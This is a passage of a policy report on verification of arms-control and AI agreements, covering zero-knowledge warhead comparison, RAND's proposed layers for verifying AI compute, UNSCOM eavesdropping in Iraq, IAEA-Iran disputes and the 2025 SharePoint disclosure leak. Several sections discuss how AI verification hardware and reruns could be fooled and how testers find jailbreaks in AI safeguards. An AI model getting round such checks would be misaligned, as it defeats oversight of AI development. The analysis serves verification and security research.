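The units taken home also create the problem this report is about, because an inspector's engineers can spend years attacking them. Under most arms-control treaties, each state takes turns as inspector and host, so engineers who learn how to fool the instrument while authenticating it could use the method when their own country is inspected. MacArthur and colleagues expect reciprocity to discourage abuse, because each host will later be an inspector. Reciprocity probably does discourage tampering that the other side might discover, but it also gives each side a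 reason to keep quiet about a flaw.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An information barrier collects secret measurements and then has to protect them. In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid collecting them. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

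In their method, the host claims that a set of warheads are all identical to a reference warhead that the inspector believes is genuine. Neutrons pass through a warhead and strike a row of detectors behind it. The detectors are tubes of gel in which neutrons leave bubbles that anyone can count, so there are no electronics to rig. The pattern of bubbles would normally reveal the warhead's structure, so the host preloads the detectors with the opposite pattern.

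Suppose a detector with nothing in front of it would record 1,200 bubbles, and one behind a thick part of the warhead would record only 500. The host secretly preloads the second detector with 700 bubbles, so after the test it holds about 1,200, as do all the others. A genuine warhead therefore produces a uniform reading across the detectors, which the inspector could have predicted before the test. If a fake lets more neutrons through at that point and adds 650 bubbles, the total is 1,350, which stands out from the rest.

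The host could cheat by preloading detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares a set of detectors for each item, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which item. A set made for a fake may then end up behind the reference warhead, where it gives the wrong total. With ten items, including the reference, a cheating host has at most a 10% chance that every set ends up with an item it matches. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, also allow for a 10% chance that the test misses a mismatch, which gives the host a 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% chance of escaping detection. Repeating the test with a new random assignment lowers that chance to about 4%, and a third test lowers it to under 1%.

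Philippe and colleagues tested the method at Princeton with seven detectors, using blocks of aluminium and steel instead of warheads. When the inspected blocks matched the reference, the totals varied about as much as chance would predict. Three of the four fakes, made by reversing the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube or removing one, produced differences that chance could hardly explain. The fourth, which replaced one steel cube with aluminium, was harder to detect because a genuine item would produce a difference that large 1.3% of the time. Inspectors would have caught it if they rejected every item whose difference had less than a 5% chance of coming from a genuine one, but they would also have rejected one genuine item in 20. With a 1% limit, they would have accepted the fake. The parties would have to agree on the limit or repeat the test.

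The method protects the host's secrets only if the host is honest. A fake warhead leaves a visible pattern that may reveal something about the real design, and Philippe and colleagues think this risk would help deter cheating. The inspector also needs a genuine reference warhead. One option is to take one from a deployed missile, on the assumption that a state wouldn't arm its missiles with fakes.

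Peter Marleau of Sandia objected in R&D World that the host controls too much of the process. To keep the preloaded pattern secret, the host has to prepare the detectors and take the measurement itself, which makes the result hard for the inspector to trust. The random assignment answers part of this objection. The inspector can also choose which detectors to use and take the rest home to check. But somebody still has to make sure the host doesn't swap a detector or add bubbles after the inspector chooses.

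*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype that lets a state prove that its warhead records comply with a treaty without revealing them. The system combines mathematical functions trusted by different countries, including a Russian standard, so neither side has to rely entirely on the other's cryptography. It can prove that the records are consistent, but an inspector still has to check that they describe real warheads.

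### Verifying agreements on AI

An agreement between rival states might limit the size of AI training runs or require certain safety tests before a company releases a model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job of checking such rules into two parts. The inspector has to confirm that the host used its declared computers as it claims, and that it has no undeclared ones. The paper, from RAND, covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and proposes six layers of verification:

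| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Record what the chips run | Inspectors may not trust the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the host's declaration | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Compare power use, for example, with the declared work | Analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
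| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | Everyone involved may be loyal to the host |
| Staff interviews | Look for contradictions | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Look for violations from outside | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own. The layers that depend on staff could provide some assurance fairly soon, but a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also describes verification of many agreements as feasible, but says that most of the methods need years of research first. It recommends starting early on data centres that both sides trust.

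A network tap would need an information barrier even more than a radiation detector does, because the data passing between chips can include a company's code and model weights. The tap would have to send this data to a secure computer that compares it with the host's declaration and reports to the inspector only whether the two match. As with the plutonium threshold, an inspector who could ask unlimited questions of their own choice might gradually reconstruct the secrets.

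As in a viewing room, a model's weights are easier to protect than a short secret. A rigged tap that leaked one bit per second would send 86,400 bits a day, about 11 kilobytes, enough to describe a new training method or a jailbreak. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years, so the host can protect the weights by strictly limiting how much data crosses the barrier.

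AI is easier to verify than warheads in one respect, because a computation can be repeated. Baker and colleagues discuss having trusted computers rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether they get the same result. Suppose the host divides its record of the run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 20 of them. An inspector who reruns 100 segments chosen at random has about an 88% chance of including at least one false segment. But the host might design the code or data to pass the rerun while hiding what it really did, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Small random differences between runs also complicate the comparison.

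Chip-based verification is vulnerable to flaws in a shared design. A few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, and a state that distrusts their governments would fear a hidden switch in every chip of a given type. Dismantling a random sample would expose a few altered chips but not a weakness they all shared. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop ways to scan a finished chip and compare it with its published design, and to create open designs for the security features. Someone would still have to check those designs for flaws.

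Taps and power meters are easier for both sides to inspect because they can be much simpler than an AI chip. Some versions could also be added to existing data centres. But the inspector would need a full account of the wiring, because even a tap that works correctly would miss data the chips exchange through an undeclared cable. The inspectors in Britain similarly needed to know about the weapon containers and the building.

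AI verification equipment would also have to change more often than nuclear detectors. Plutonium gives off the same radiation every year, so the parties could authenticate a detector once and keep it sealed. AI developers often change their chips and training methods, so the verification software would need updates, and each update would give both sides a new reason for suspicion.

### Who should attack the equipment, and who keeps the results

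Baker and colleagues want red teams to attack verification equipment before states rely on it. They suggest using companies, intelligence agencies or a contest run by NIST, but their list of research tasks doesn't specify who would keep the results. This matters because a flaw in a verification device could be more useful to a state than to any criminal, and an intelligence agency that found one would be well placed to exploit it.

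The rivals could test the equipment together. If engineers from both countries find a flaw jointly, neither government can exploit it without the other knowing how. Joint work also makes it easier to agree on a repair, and it helped the American observers at Sarov understand what they were seeing. But neither side would want to show the other its best methods of attack. A state with a secret way of altering chips will probably leave it out of a joint test, so the equipment may pass without being tested against the attack that matters most.

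Separate national teams don't have this problem. Tolk expects all parties to look for vulnerabilities themselves, and random selection lets each side take units home and attack them with any method it likes. But each team then decides alone whether to report what it finds. A state has good reason to report a flaw that would let a rival's device leak the state's own secrets. It has less reason to report one that would let any host deceive the device, especially if it doubts that the other side will find the same flaw.

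Brotz suggests that organisations cooperate, with one developing the equipment and another testing it blind. The developers might produce 40 circuit boards, alter 20 of them and ask the testers to identify the altered ones. If the testers catch 18 of these and wrongly reject only one of the others, both sides can measure how well the inspection works without the testers having to explain their methods. But a rival who altered the boards would also learn which two alterations the testers missed. It would be safer for a third party to mark the answers and release only the totals.

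The parties to an AI agreement could store test reports under a joint seal, so that neither side could open them alone. MacArthur and colleagues propose storing spare instruments this way, and in the 2009 exercise in Norway, the host and inspector held the measurement data jointly until the host released them. However, the testers would still remember any flaw they had found.

For AI agreements, a combination of public, joint and separate testing seems best. Before anyone installs the equipment, the parties could publish its design and invite outsiders to attack it, as NIST did with AES. Both sides would then learn of flaws while they are still easy to fix. The parties could test the finished equipment together, and each could privately attack units chosen at random. Publishing a flaw becomes riskier once the devices are in thousands of data centres, because replacing hardware takes far longer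 than updating a classifier and a cheating host could use the flaw in the meantime. The parties would therefore need to agree in advance on what happens when a private test finds a flaw, including whether the inspector must show how the attack works. If the inspector doesn't have to, the host can dismiss the finding as a bluff and has little chance of repairing the flaw.

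## Inspectors who also serve a state

An international inspectorate, which inspects on behalf of many states, may borrow its staff from governments. This makes it less clear whom an inspector works for than when two rivals test each other's equipment with their own engineers. An inspector has a dual loyalty if they work for both the inspectorate and a government with its own aims. A chemist on loan from a defence ministry may do the inspectorate's work honestly and still tell the ministry everything they saw.

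People often use "spying" for two different practices. In the first, inspectors use national intelligence, such as a government's satellite photograph that shows them where to look. This can be proper if the inspectorate's rules allow it. In the second, an intelligence service uses the inspections to collect information for its own government, during visits that the host accepted for another purpose. In Iraq in the 1990s, United Nations inspectors used national intelligence with permission, American agencies reportedly used the inspections without permission, and one eavesdropping operation is hard to classify.

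### How inspectors in Iraq came to eavesdrop

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to enforce this, while the IAEA handled the nuclear part. UNSCOM relied mainly on staff that governments lent and kept paying, according to the United Nations (2000) plan for its successor. TIME reported in January 1999 that at least 40 countries besides the United States had helped, and that Russia had sent a senior KGB officer.

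Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the beginning. The Council on Foreign Relations' *IRAQ* describes troops firing warning shots at unarmed inspectors, and officials stalling them at the gate while others removed material from the site. Iraq also spied on UN staff. It denied having any nuclear weapons capacity until national intelligence agencies gave the IAEA evidence that led inspectors to a secret programme, and it hid the full extent of its biological weapons programme until 1995.

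That year Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of the Iraqi president Saddam Hussein, fled to Jordan and described how Iraq hid its weapons. The organisations that moved the weapons also guarded Saddam, so anyone who listened to their radios to find weapons would also learn how they protected him, whatever the listener's intentions.

Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces a January 1999 *Washington Post* article describing what UNSCOM did next. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer working as an inspector, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial scanners and recorders. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's Swedish chairman, approved the missions in 1996. Inspectors carried the equipment around Iraq and recorded coded radio messages, which UNSCOM sent to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. Some messages warned weapons sites that inspectors were coming. The translations arrived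 too late to help on the day, but inspectors learned from them how Iraq hid things. Ekeus said he had told Security Council members in early 1997 that the work might also yield information about Saddam's movements.

UNSCOM tried to keep that information from spreading. In *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, Lynch (1999) reported for *The Boston Globe* that inspectors had to sign a contract promising never to reveal what they found to their governments. Ritter told Lynch that the team threw away anything about Saddam's personal safety. But the governments that decoded the recordings already had them, so they could learn what was on them without any inspector breaking that promise.

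In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and replaced the portable scanners with automatic devices, which sent the messages by satellite to the NSA. American officials said inspectors would have been in danger if Iraq had caught them with the scanners. Ritter said Washington had pushed out Britain and Israel to control the results. From then on, only UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler of Australia, and his American deputy could see the intercepted material.

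American officials confirmed much of this in January 1999. They said they had passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam's government, which they said had proved of little value. UNSCOM had no way to check. Ritter complained that the inspectors had received no briefings by the time he resigned in August 1998. The officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter. Butler denied handing any such operation to the Americans or using UNSCOM to help them.

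In 1996 the inspectorate decided what to record, and governments helped interpret it. By mid-1998, although the stated purpose had not changed, a government decided what to record and how much of it to show the inspectorate.

### The antennas in the camera system

In March 1999 the *Post* reported a separate operation that UNSCOM had never approved. In 1996 UNSCOM had installed equipment to send pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. According to Springer's summary of the report in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the American technicians who installed and ran this equipment hid antennas in it that picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* adds that, according to the *Post*, the spying lasted three years and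 UNSCOM neither knew of it nor benefited from it.

The *Post* relied on documents and unnamed officials. A White House spokesman refused to comment on whether the United States had acted without UNSCOM's knowledge, but said that everything it did was meant to support the inspectors. Butler, Ekeus and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing of such an operation. Their denials are consistent with the report, which says that the Americans hid the antennas from UNSCOM. But the evidence is weaker than for the 1996 eavesdropping, which both governments and UN officials acknowledged. It is even weaker for a claim in Ritter's book that CIA officers on an inspection team might have organised a coup attempt in June 1996. Ritter apparently offered no proof of this.

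Iraq stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October. In December the UN withdrew its staff, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* cites newspaper reports, based on sources in Annan's office, that information gathered through UNSCOM had helped Washington choose targets. Lynch called this unclear. The bombs hit organisations that the inspectors had been studying, and the home of the man in charge of concealment. A headquarters is easy to find by other means and a private home is harder, but hitting either one doesn't prove where the information came from. American officials conceded to TIME that the intercepts contained details of possible targets, but said this had helped only moderately.

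UNSCOM's inspectors never returned to Iraq. The newspaper reports made it much harder to send the same organisation back, though they appeared after Iraq had expelled the inspectors and so can't have caused the expulsion. Russia was already calling for UNSCOM's abolition. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

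### Whether the inspectors could have done without it

Defenders of the arrangement can point to the IAEA's record in Iraq before the Gulf War. The agency had independent, long-term staff but no intelligence, and its inspections missed a secret uranium enrichment programme. Afterwards it began to use satellite pictures and information from intelligence services. The UN Security Council passed resolutions asking states to assist UNSCOM, and Ekeus said the eavesdropping had helped it counter Iraq's methods of hiding weapons. An inspectorate that refuses all national intelligence may miss what a host hides well.

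This is a good defence of accepting tips. It is also a fairly good defence of the 1996 missions, because nobody could have listened to the people hiding the weapons without also hearing Saddam's guards. A senior American spy asked TIME, "are we supposed to put our fingers in our ears?" But an inspectorate can control who listens, and UNSCOM no longer had that control after March 1998. The defence doesn't cover the hidden antennas, because an operation that UNSCOM knew nothing about, aimed at ordinary military messages, could hardly have helped it find weapons.

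### What the United Nations changed

A panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reviewed the inspections in early 1999. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so it was unlikely to be hostile to inspectors. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly where possible and limit its use of staff whom governments supply for free. The panel also wanted intelligence to flow only one way, to the inspectorate, and nobody to use the monitoring for purposes outside the Security Council's resolutions.

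UNMOVIC adopted most of this. The UN paid its staff, and Article 100 of the UN Charter barred them from taking instructions from any government and barred governments from trying to influence them. The chairman could accept experts provided free of charge only in special circumstances. Such rules stop a government from directing inspectors by paying their salary, but inspectors still remember what they learned, and the rules can't stop them from working for a government later. Amorim's panel wanted the staff agreements to be enforceable and admitted that this would need full cooperation from member states, though a state that had gained from a breach would have little reason to help punish it.

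UNMOVIC could also buy its own equipment with money from Iraqi oil sales. This is probably the best protection against another set of hidden antennas, because the American technicians had been able to hide the earlier ones by installing and maintaining equipment for an organisation that depended on gifts.

Intelligence from governments could enter UNMOVIC only through its chairman or a single office, whose head would assess it and share it with as few people as possible. Information was supposed to flow only inward, which prevented inspectors from trading their findings for tips. Staff could still reveal a little, because the plan allowed them to tell intelligence services what information would be of particular interest. Asking about one factory, for example, would reveal that UNMOVIC suspected it.

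Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, was UNMOVIC's first chairman. In a lecture to trainee inspectors, *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification* (Blix, 2000), he ruled out electronic eavesdropping whether or not the Security Council's resolutions would have allowed it. He also told inspectors not to seek knowledge of Iraq's conventional forces unless it bore on banned weapons, and to keep confidential anything they learned by accident. Ruling out eavesdropping meant giving up a method that had worked, but it let UNMOVIC say truthfully that it didn't spy.

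The UN also lost experienced staff in the move from UNSCOM to UNMOVIC. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and the rest had to compete for the new jobs. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, reported that some Security Council members wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced inspectors out, and that Blix was resisting. Arms Control Today's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food* says that Blix expected to hire some of UNSCOM's inspectors to preserve its institutional memory.

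None of this persuaded Iraq to let UNMOVIC in. Its inspectors first arrived in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade, and left the following March, days before the invasion.

### Refusing an inspector, and keeping secrets

Permanent inspectorates give hosts some protection against individual inspectors. Under the IAEA's standard inspection agreement, the agency proposes each inspector by name and nationality, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. The state can also withdraw its acceptance later. In either case the agency must propose someone else, and if repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, its director general can take the matter to the agency's governing board.

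This right of refusal lets a host keep out a suspected spy without proof, but it doesn't protect against a spy the host has accepted. It also lets a host remove the people who know its sites best, as Iran did in September 2023 when it withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar right, but a state can't use it against a team after receiving notice of an inspection, so it can't delay that visit by objecting to the inspectors.

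Both organisations also have confidentiality rules. The IAEA's standard agreement forbids it to pass on what it learns from a state, except to board members and staff who need the information for their work. Employees of the OPCW, which inspects for chemical weapons, sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and a commission of member states handles disputes about breaches. These rules discourage careless talk and give a host state harmed by a breach somewhere to complain. They don't stop member states from passing on the reports they are entitled to receive.

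In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*, Kazem Gharibabadi, then Iran's ambassador in Vienna, says that Iran has objected for more than two decades to leaks of the agency's reports and to how much detail the reports contain. The complaint about leaks is justified, because journalists saw a confidential report on Iran the same day the agency sent it to its members, on November 13, 2026.

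### Iran accuses the IAEA

In June 2025, Iran said it had obtained a large collection of secret Israeli documents. Iranian sources said these showed that the IAEA had passed Iran's confidential communications to Israel. *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, from the Israeli news site Ynet, found that the first documents Iran released were mostly a former Israeli envoy's emails about an academic panel. According to Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025), others concerned contacts between the envoy and Rafael Grossi, including a request for an urgent meeting in May 2016. Grossi, now the agency's director general, was then Argentina's ambassador to it. A meeting between two ambassadors is weak evidence that inspectors' secrets later reached Israel.

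In Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025), Grossi says the agency, for its part, had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents some years earlier. A state that knows what inspectors suspect can prepare for them, so an inspectorate has to protect its files from the states it inspects as well as from those states' enemies.

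Iran released documents about Grossi on June 12, the day the IAEA's board declared it in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. Fair Observer's *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025) reports that Iran then accused the agency of divulging information that made the strikes possible. Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog* reports that Iran later claimed Israel had been monitoring the agency. If Israel stole the information that way, it didn't need a disloyal inspector, and rules about loyalty would not have prevented the theft.

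In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes. The IAEA had quoted Grossi as saying that nuclear facilities "should never be attacked", because of the risk of a radiological accident, but the agency hadn't condemned the countries responsible. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that Iran was legally obliged to grant access.

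Since the strikes, the IAEA has inspected only one Iranian site, the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The IAEA last confirmed Iran's stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, a few days before the bombing. Its guidelines call for a check every month, so by November 2026 it had missed about 17. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On December 7 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, confirmed that there were no inspectors in the country, according to Iran's state-run PressTV (*IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

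Iran's worry about information is reasonable even if every inspector is loyal. An honest report on a bombed site would tell the IAEA's members what had survived, and one of those members, the United States, had bombed the sites and was threatening to do so again. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also wrote to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. That much money might tempt an inspector.

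### What a host gains from the accusation

A host risks little by accusing inspectors of spying, and the accusation is hard to disprove. To show that nothing leaked, an inspectorate would have to open its confidential files, and even then it couldn't prove that no employee had ever talked. Meanwhile, diplomats argue about the inspectors' conduct rather than what the host may be hiding.

Iraq took advantage of this by accusing UNSCOM of spying for the United States, barring the commission's American employees and declaring a growing number of "presidential sites" off limits. Iraq was hiding weapons programmes at the time, but the accusation turned out to be partly true. Such an accusation is therefore poor evidence about whether the host is cheating, because a host with secret weapons and a host whose secrets have leaked would both make it.

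The remedies a host will accept are better evidence of what it fears. A host that mainly fears leaks should be interested in inspectors of other nationalities, less detailed reports, or instruments that show only a yes or no. Iran has asked for something similar. PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reports that Eslami wanted agreed rules for inspecting sites in wartime, which could limit what inspectors record and who reads it. But *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports him saying that inspections must wait until the agency condemns the attacks. A condemnation might make another attack politically harder, but it would not make any information safer. Eslami also said that the suspension had nothing to do with secrecy, which nobody outside Iran can check while the suspension lasts.

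Accusations against inspectors do the most damage when they are true. The IAEA could point to the thin evidence in Iran's documents, whereas UNSCOM had to explain an operation that American officials had confirmed. Annan, Butler and Ekeus all worried that the charges would make future arms control agreements harder to verify. If a state abuses one inspection, every later host can cite that abuse as an argument against inspectors.

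### Borrowed experts in an AI testing body

An international body that tested AI safeguards would probably have to borrow staff, as UNSCOM did. Few people can find a universal jailbreak in a well-defended model, and some of the most skilled are government employees, for example at the UK institute. Suppose a government lends one of them to the body for a year to test a model from a rival country. If the body followed UNMOVIC's rules, it would pay the tester's salary and forbid the tester to take instructions from home. Those rules would help during the year, but the tester would then take knowledge of how the rival's safeguard fails back to a government that might also employ hackers.

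If experts from several countries must reproduce a jailbreak before the body reports it, no single government can easily invent a failure to embarrass a rival's company. But each country represented is another route by which the jailbreak could leak. If, for illustration, each expert independently had a 5% chance of passing a finding to their government, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14% with three experts and about 40% with ten. So it would make sense to let many countries check the results but show only a few people, preferably permanent employees, the details of the safeguard and the attacks that work. Experts on loan could do work from which they would learn less, such as checking whether a repaired safeguard blocks attacks that are already public.

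The body would also face the difficulty UNSCOM had with Saddam's guards. To find out whether a model's cyber safeguards hold, testers have to see what the model does when the safeguards fail, and this shows how good it is at hacking. That information would be valuable to a rival government. Blix's rule about knowledge acquired by accident would apply, but it would be safer to give governments only an agreed verdict, as an information barrier does.

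The body should vet its tools as carefully as its people. It should not run its tests on software or computers that one member supplies and maintains. It should also be careful about AI assistants, because if testers use a company's model to look for jailbreaks, the company may have a record of every attack they tried, and its government may be able to demand that record. The body can avoid this by downloading a model and running it on its own machines, even if that model is somewhat less capable.

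A developer or its government should be able to refuse individual testers, but only before a test is announced and only up to some limit, since otherwise it would refuse the best ones. The parties should also agree in advance on what happens when a host accuses a tester of spying. The body could keep sealed records of what each tester saw and let a small panel from uninvolved countries examine them. It could also replace the accused tester immediately, without proof, while the others continued the test. This would address a host's concern about one person without letting it use the accusation to stop the test.

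## Who is told about a flaw, and when

An AI developer can repair a safeguard only after someone tells it about the flaw. Until the repair is ready, anyone else who hears about the flaw could exploit it or accidentally reveal it. Software companies and the people who test their products have dealt with this problem for decades.

### Coordinated disclosure

Their usual approach is called coordinated disclosure, and it normally goes like this:

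1. Someone finds a flaw and reports it privately to the software's maker.
2. The maker reproduces the flaw to confirm it and judges how serious it is.
3. The two sides agree on an embargo, typically a few months, during which neither publishes anything.
4. The maker writes a patch and releases it.
5. The finder publishes the details, sometimes after a further delay so that users can install the patch.

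In 2026, the security company Rapid7 reported a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. It announced the flaw when a patch was available, but allowed itself up to 30 more days to publish the full technical details.

When a flaw affects several companies' products, a coordinator can pass the report to all of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has done this since 1988. It arranges repairs and embargoes, and no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. The prospect of publication gives each company a reason to fix the flaw quickly.

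An embargo works only if everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet, so each person told before the patch adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose a company warns 100 partners each month about upcoming patches, and each partner independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking that month's warnings. Even with partners this reliable, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% in any one month and about 70% over a year.

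### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. In 2008 it set up the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security firms details of the flaws in advance so that they can protect customers who haven't installed the patches yet. An antivirus maker, for instance, can block attacks as soon as the patch is public. Partners sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Microsoft sometimes gives them proof-of-concept code, which shows how to exploit a flaw.

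By 2025 MAPP had around 100 partners. The Wire China reported that most heard about patches 24 hours before release, while a smaller, vetted group could hear up to two weeks before.

Microsoft already knew that partners in the programme could leak information. In 2012 it announced that it had removed a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement (Wee, 2012, *MAPP Update*). In 2021 it suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking information about flaws in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws*.

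The most serious suspicion arose in 2025, over flaws in the version of SharePoint that customers run on their own servers:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | A researcher demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in Berlin |
| June 24 | Microsoft notified MAPP partners |
| July 3 | Microsoft sent a second notification |
| July 7 | Microsoft sent a third notification, and hackers made the first known attempts to exploit the flaws |
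| July 8 | Microsoft released patches |
| About July 18 | Security firms noticed a wave of attacks on SharePoint servers |
| By July 22 | Microsoft had released more thorough patches |

The researcher worked for the cybersecurity arm of Viettel, a telecommunications company run by Vietnam's military. A host that screened testers by employer might well have turned the researcher away. But the researcher demonstrated the flaw at a contest held to get flaws fixed, and won $100,000.

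The attackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) blamed two groups working for the Chinese state and a third group, probably based in China, that used the flaws to spread ransomware. China denies carrying out hacking operations.

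### A leak or a bad patch

Dustin Childs works for the Zero Day Initiative, the part of the security company Trend Micro that ran the Berlin contest. In Business Day's *Microsoft probes potential leak in SharePoint hack* (2025), Childs says the "likeliest scenario" is that someone in MAPP used the notifications to build the exploits. Experts who spoke to The Wire China were also suspicious because several groups had attacked at once, which is unusual and suggests a common source.

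The rival explanation is that Microsoft's repair was poor. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025) describes how hackers got round the July 8 patches, and quotes the security firm Sophos as saying that the hackers developed these methods after the patches came out. This explains the wave of attacks from about July 18, but not the attempts on July 7, before there was a patch to study or get round.

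Childs told The Register that the exploit in use on July 7 could already get past the next day's patch, according to Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?*. If so, the attackers probably knew what the patch would change, and a leak becomes much more likely. But Microsoft says the attempts on July 7 used the two original flaws, and it lists the ways around the patch as separate flaws. If Microsoft is right, the attackers only needed to know about the original flaws.

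The hackers might have found those flaws by themselves. Anyone who followed the Berlin contest knew in May that SharePoint had a serious weakness. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable pointed out that the researcher Soroush Dalili had used Google's AI model Gemini to help reproduce the attack, and that the hackers might have done something similar.

The timing is weaker evidence of a leak than it looks. About 54 days passed between the contest and the patch, and 14 of them came after the first notification. If hackers working without a leak were equally likely to begin attacking on any of those days, they had about a 26% chance of beginning in the last 14. Someone who first thought a leak and an independent discovery equally likely should therefore put the probability of a leak at about 80%. That is probably still too high, because hackers who started work in May would have needed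 time to prepare, making an attack late in the period more likely. A leak could also have come from outside MAPP, for example from someone at Microsoft.

A Microsoft spokesman said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause". The company gave MAPP partners no guidance on the two later flaws. Childs thought this might be because Microsoft no longer trusted them or because it was too busy.

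An embargo does little good if the patch released at the end of it doesn't work. Even if there was a leak in this case, the faulty patch may well have done more damage. Hackers attacked about 100 organisations in a single weekend after the patch had failed. Telling fewer people about the flaw would not have prevented those attacks, unless the hackers needed leaked details to get round the patch.

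### What Microsoft changed

In July 2025 Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Instead, these partners got a general written description at the same time as the patch. They now get general information six hours before the patch, but still no code. Partners without this reporting duty can start with 24 hours' notice, and experienced ones get five days.

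Applicants must also tell Microsoft about any duty to report flaws to third parties. This lets Microsoft limit a firm's access without accusing it of anything. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu were still on its list of partners in June 2026. But the restriction covers only legal obligations, not betrayal or theft.

The change also delays protection for customers of the restricted firms, some of whom are ordinary users of Microsoft's products in China. Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that having Chinese partners in the programme was still a good thing because it showed the United States more of what China could do. But Dakota Cary of the security firm SentinelOne called the restriction a "fantastic change", since Chinese companies have to respond to their government's incentives.

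### China's duty to report flaws

The duty that worried Microsoft comes from regulations China published in July 2021 and put into force that September. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that companies must report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not publish proof-of-concept code or exaggerate a flaw's severity. The government therefore usually hears about a flaw while it is still exploitable.

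Accounts differ on who has to report. Claims Journal says the rule applies to any company or researcher who identifies a flaw. A summary by the law firm Han Kun says companies that provide network products must report flaws in those products. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, describes the rule as a duty on network operators. Cary and Del Rosso say it covers flaws in products that a company makes or uses, and apparently also flaws that researchers find in other companies' code. They cite Alibaba Cloud, which regulators punished for not reporting a flaw in Log4j, a widely used program that Alibaba had not written.

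This matters for MAPP because, on Han Kun's narrower reading, a security firm that only hears about a flaw in a Microsoft product might have no duty to report it. But The Wire China found that 12 of the 19 Chinese firms in MAPP were official supporters of a flaw database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service. Ten had the highest status, which requires submitting at least 20 flaws a year, including at least three critical ones.

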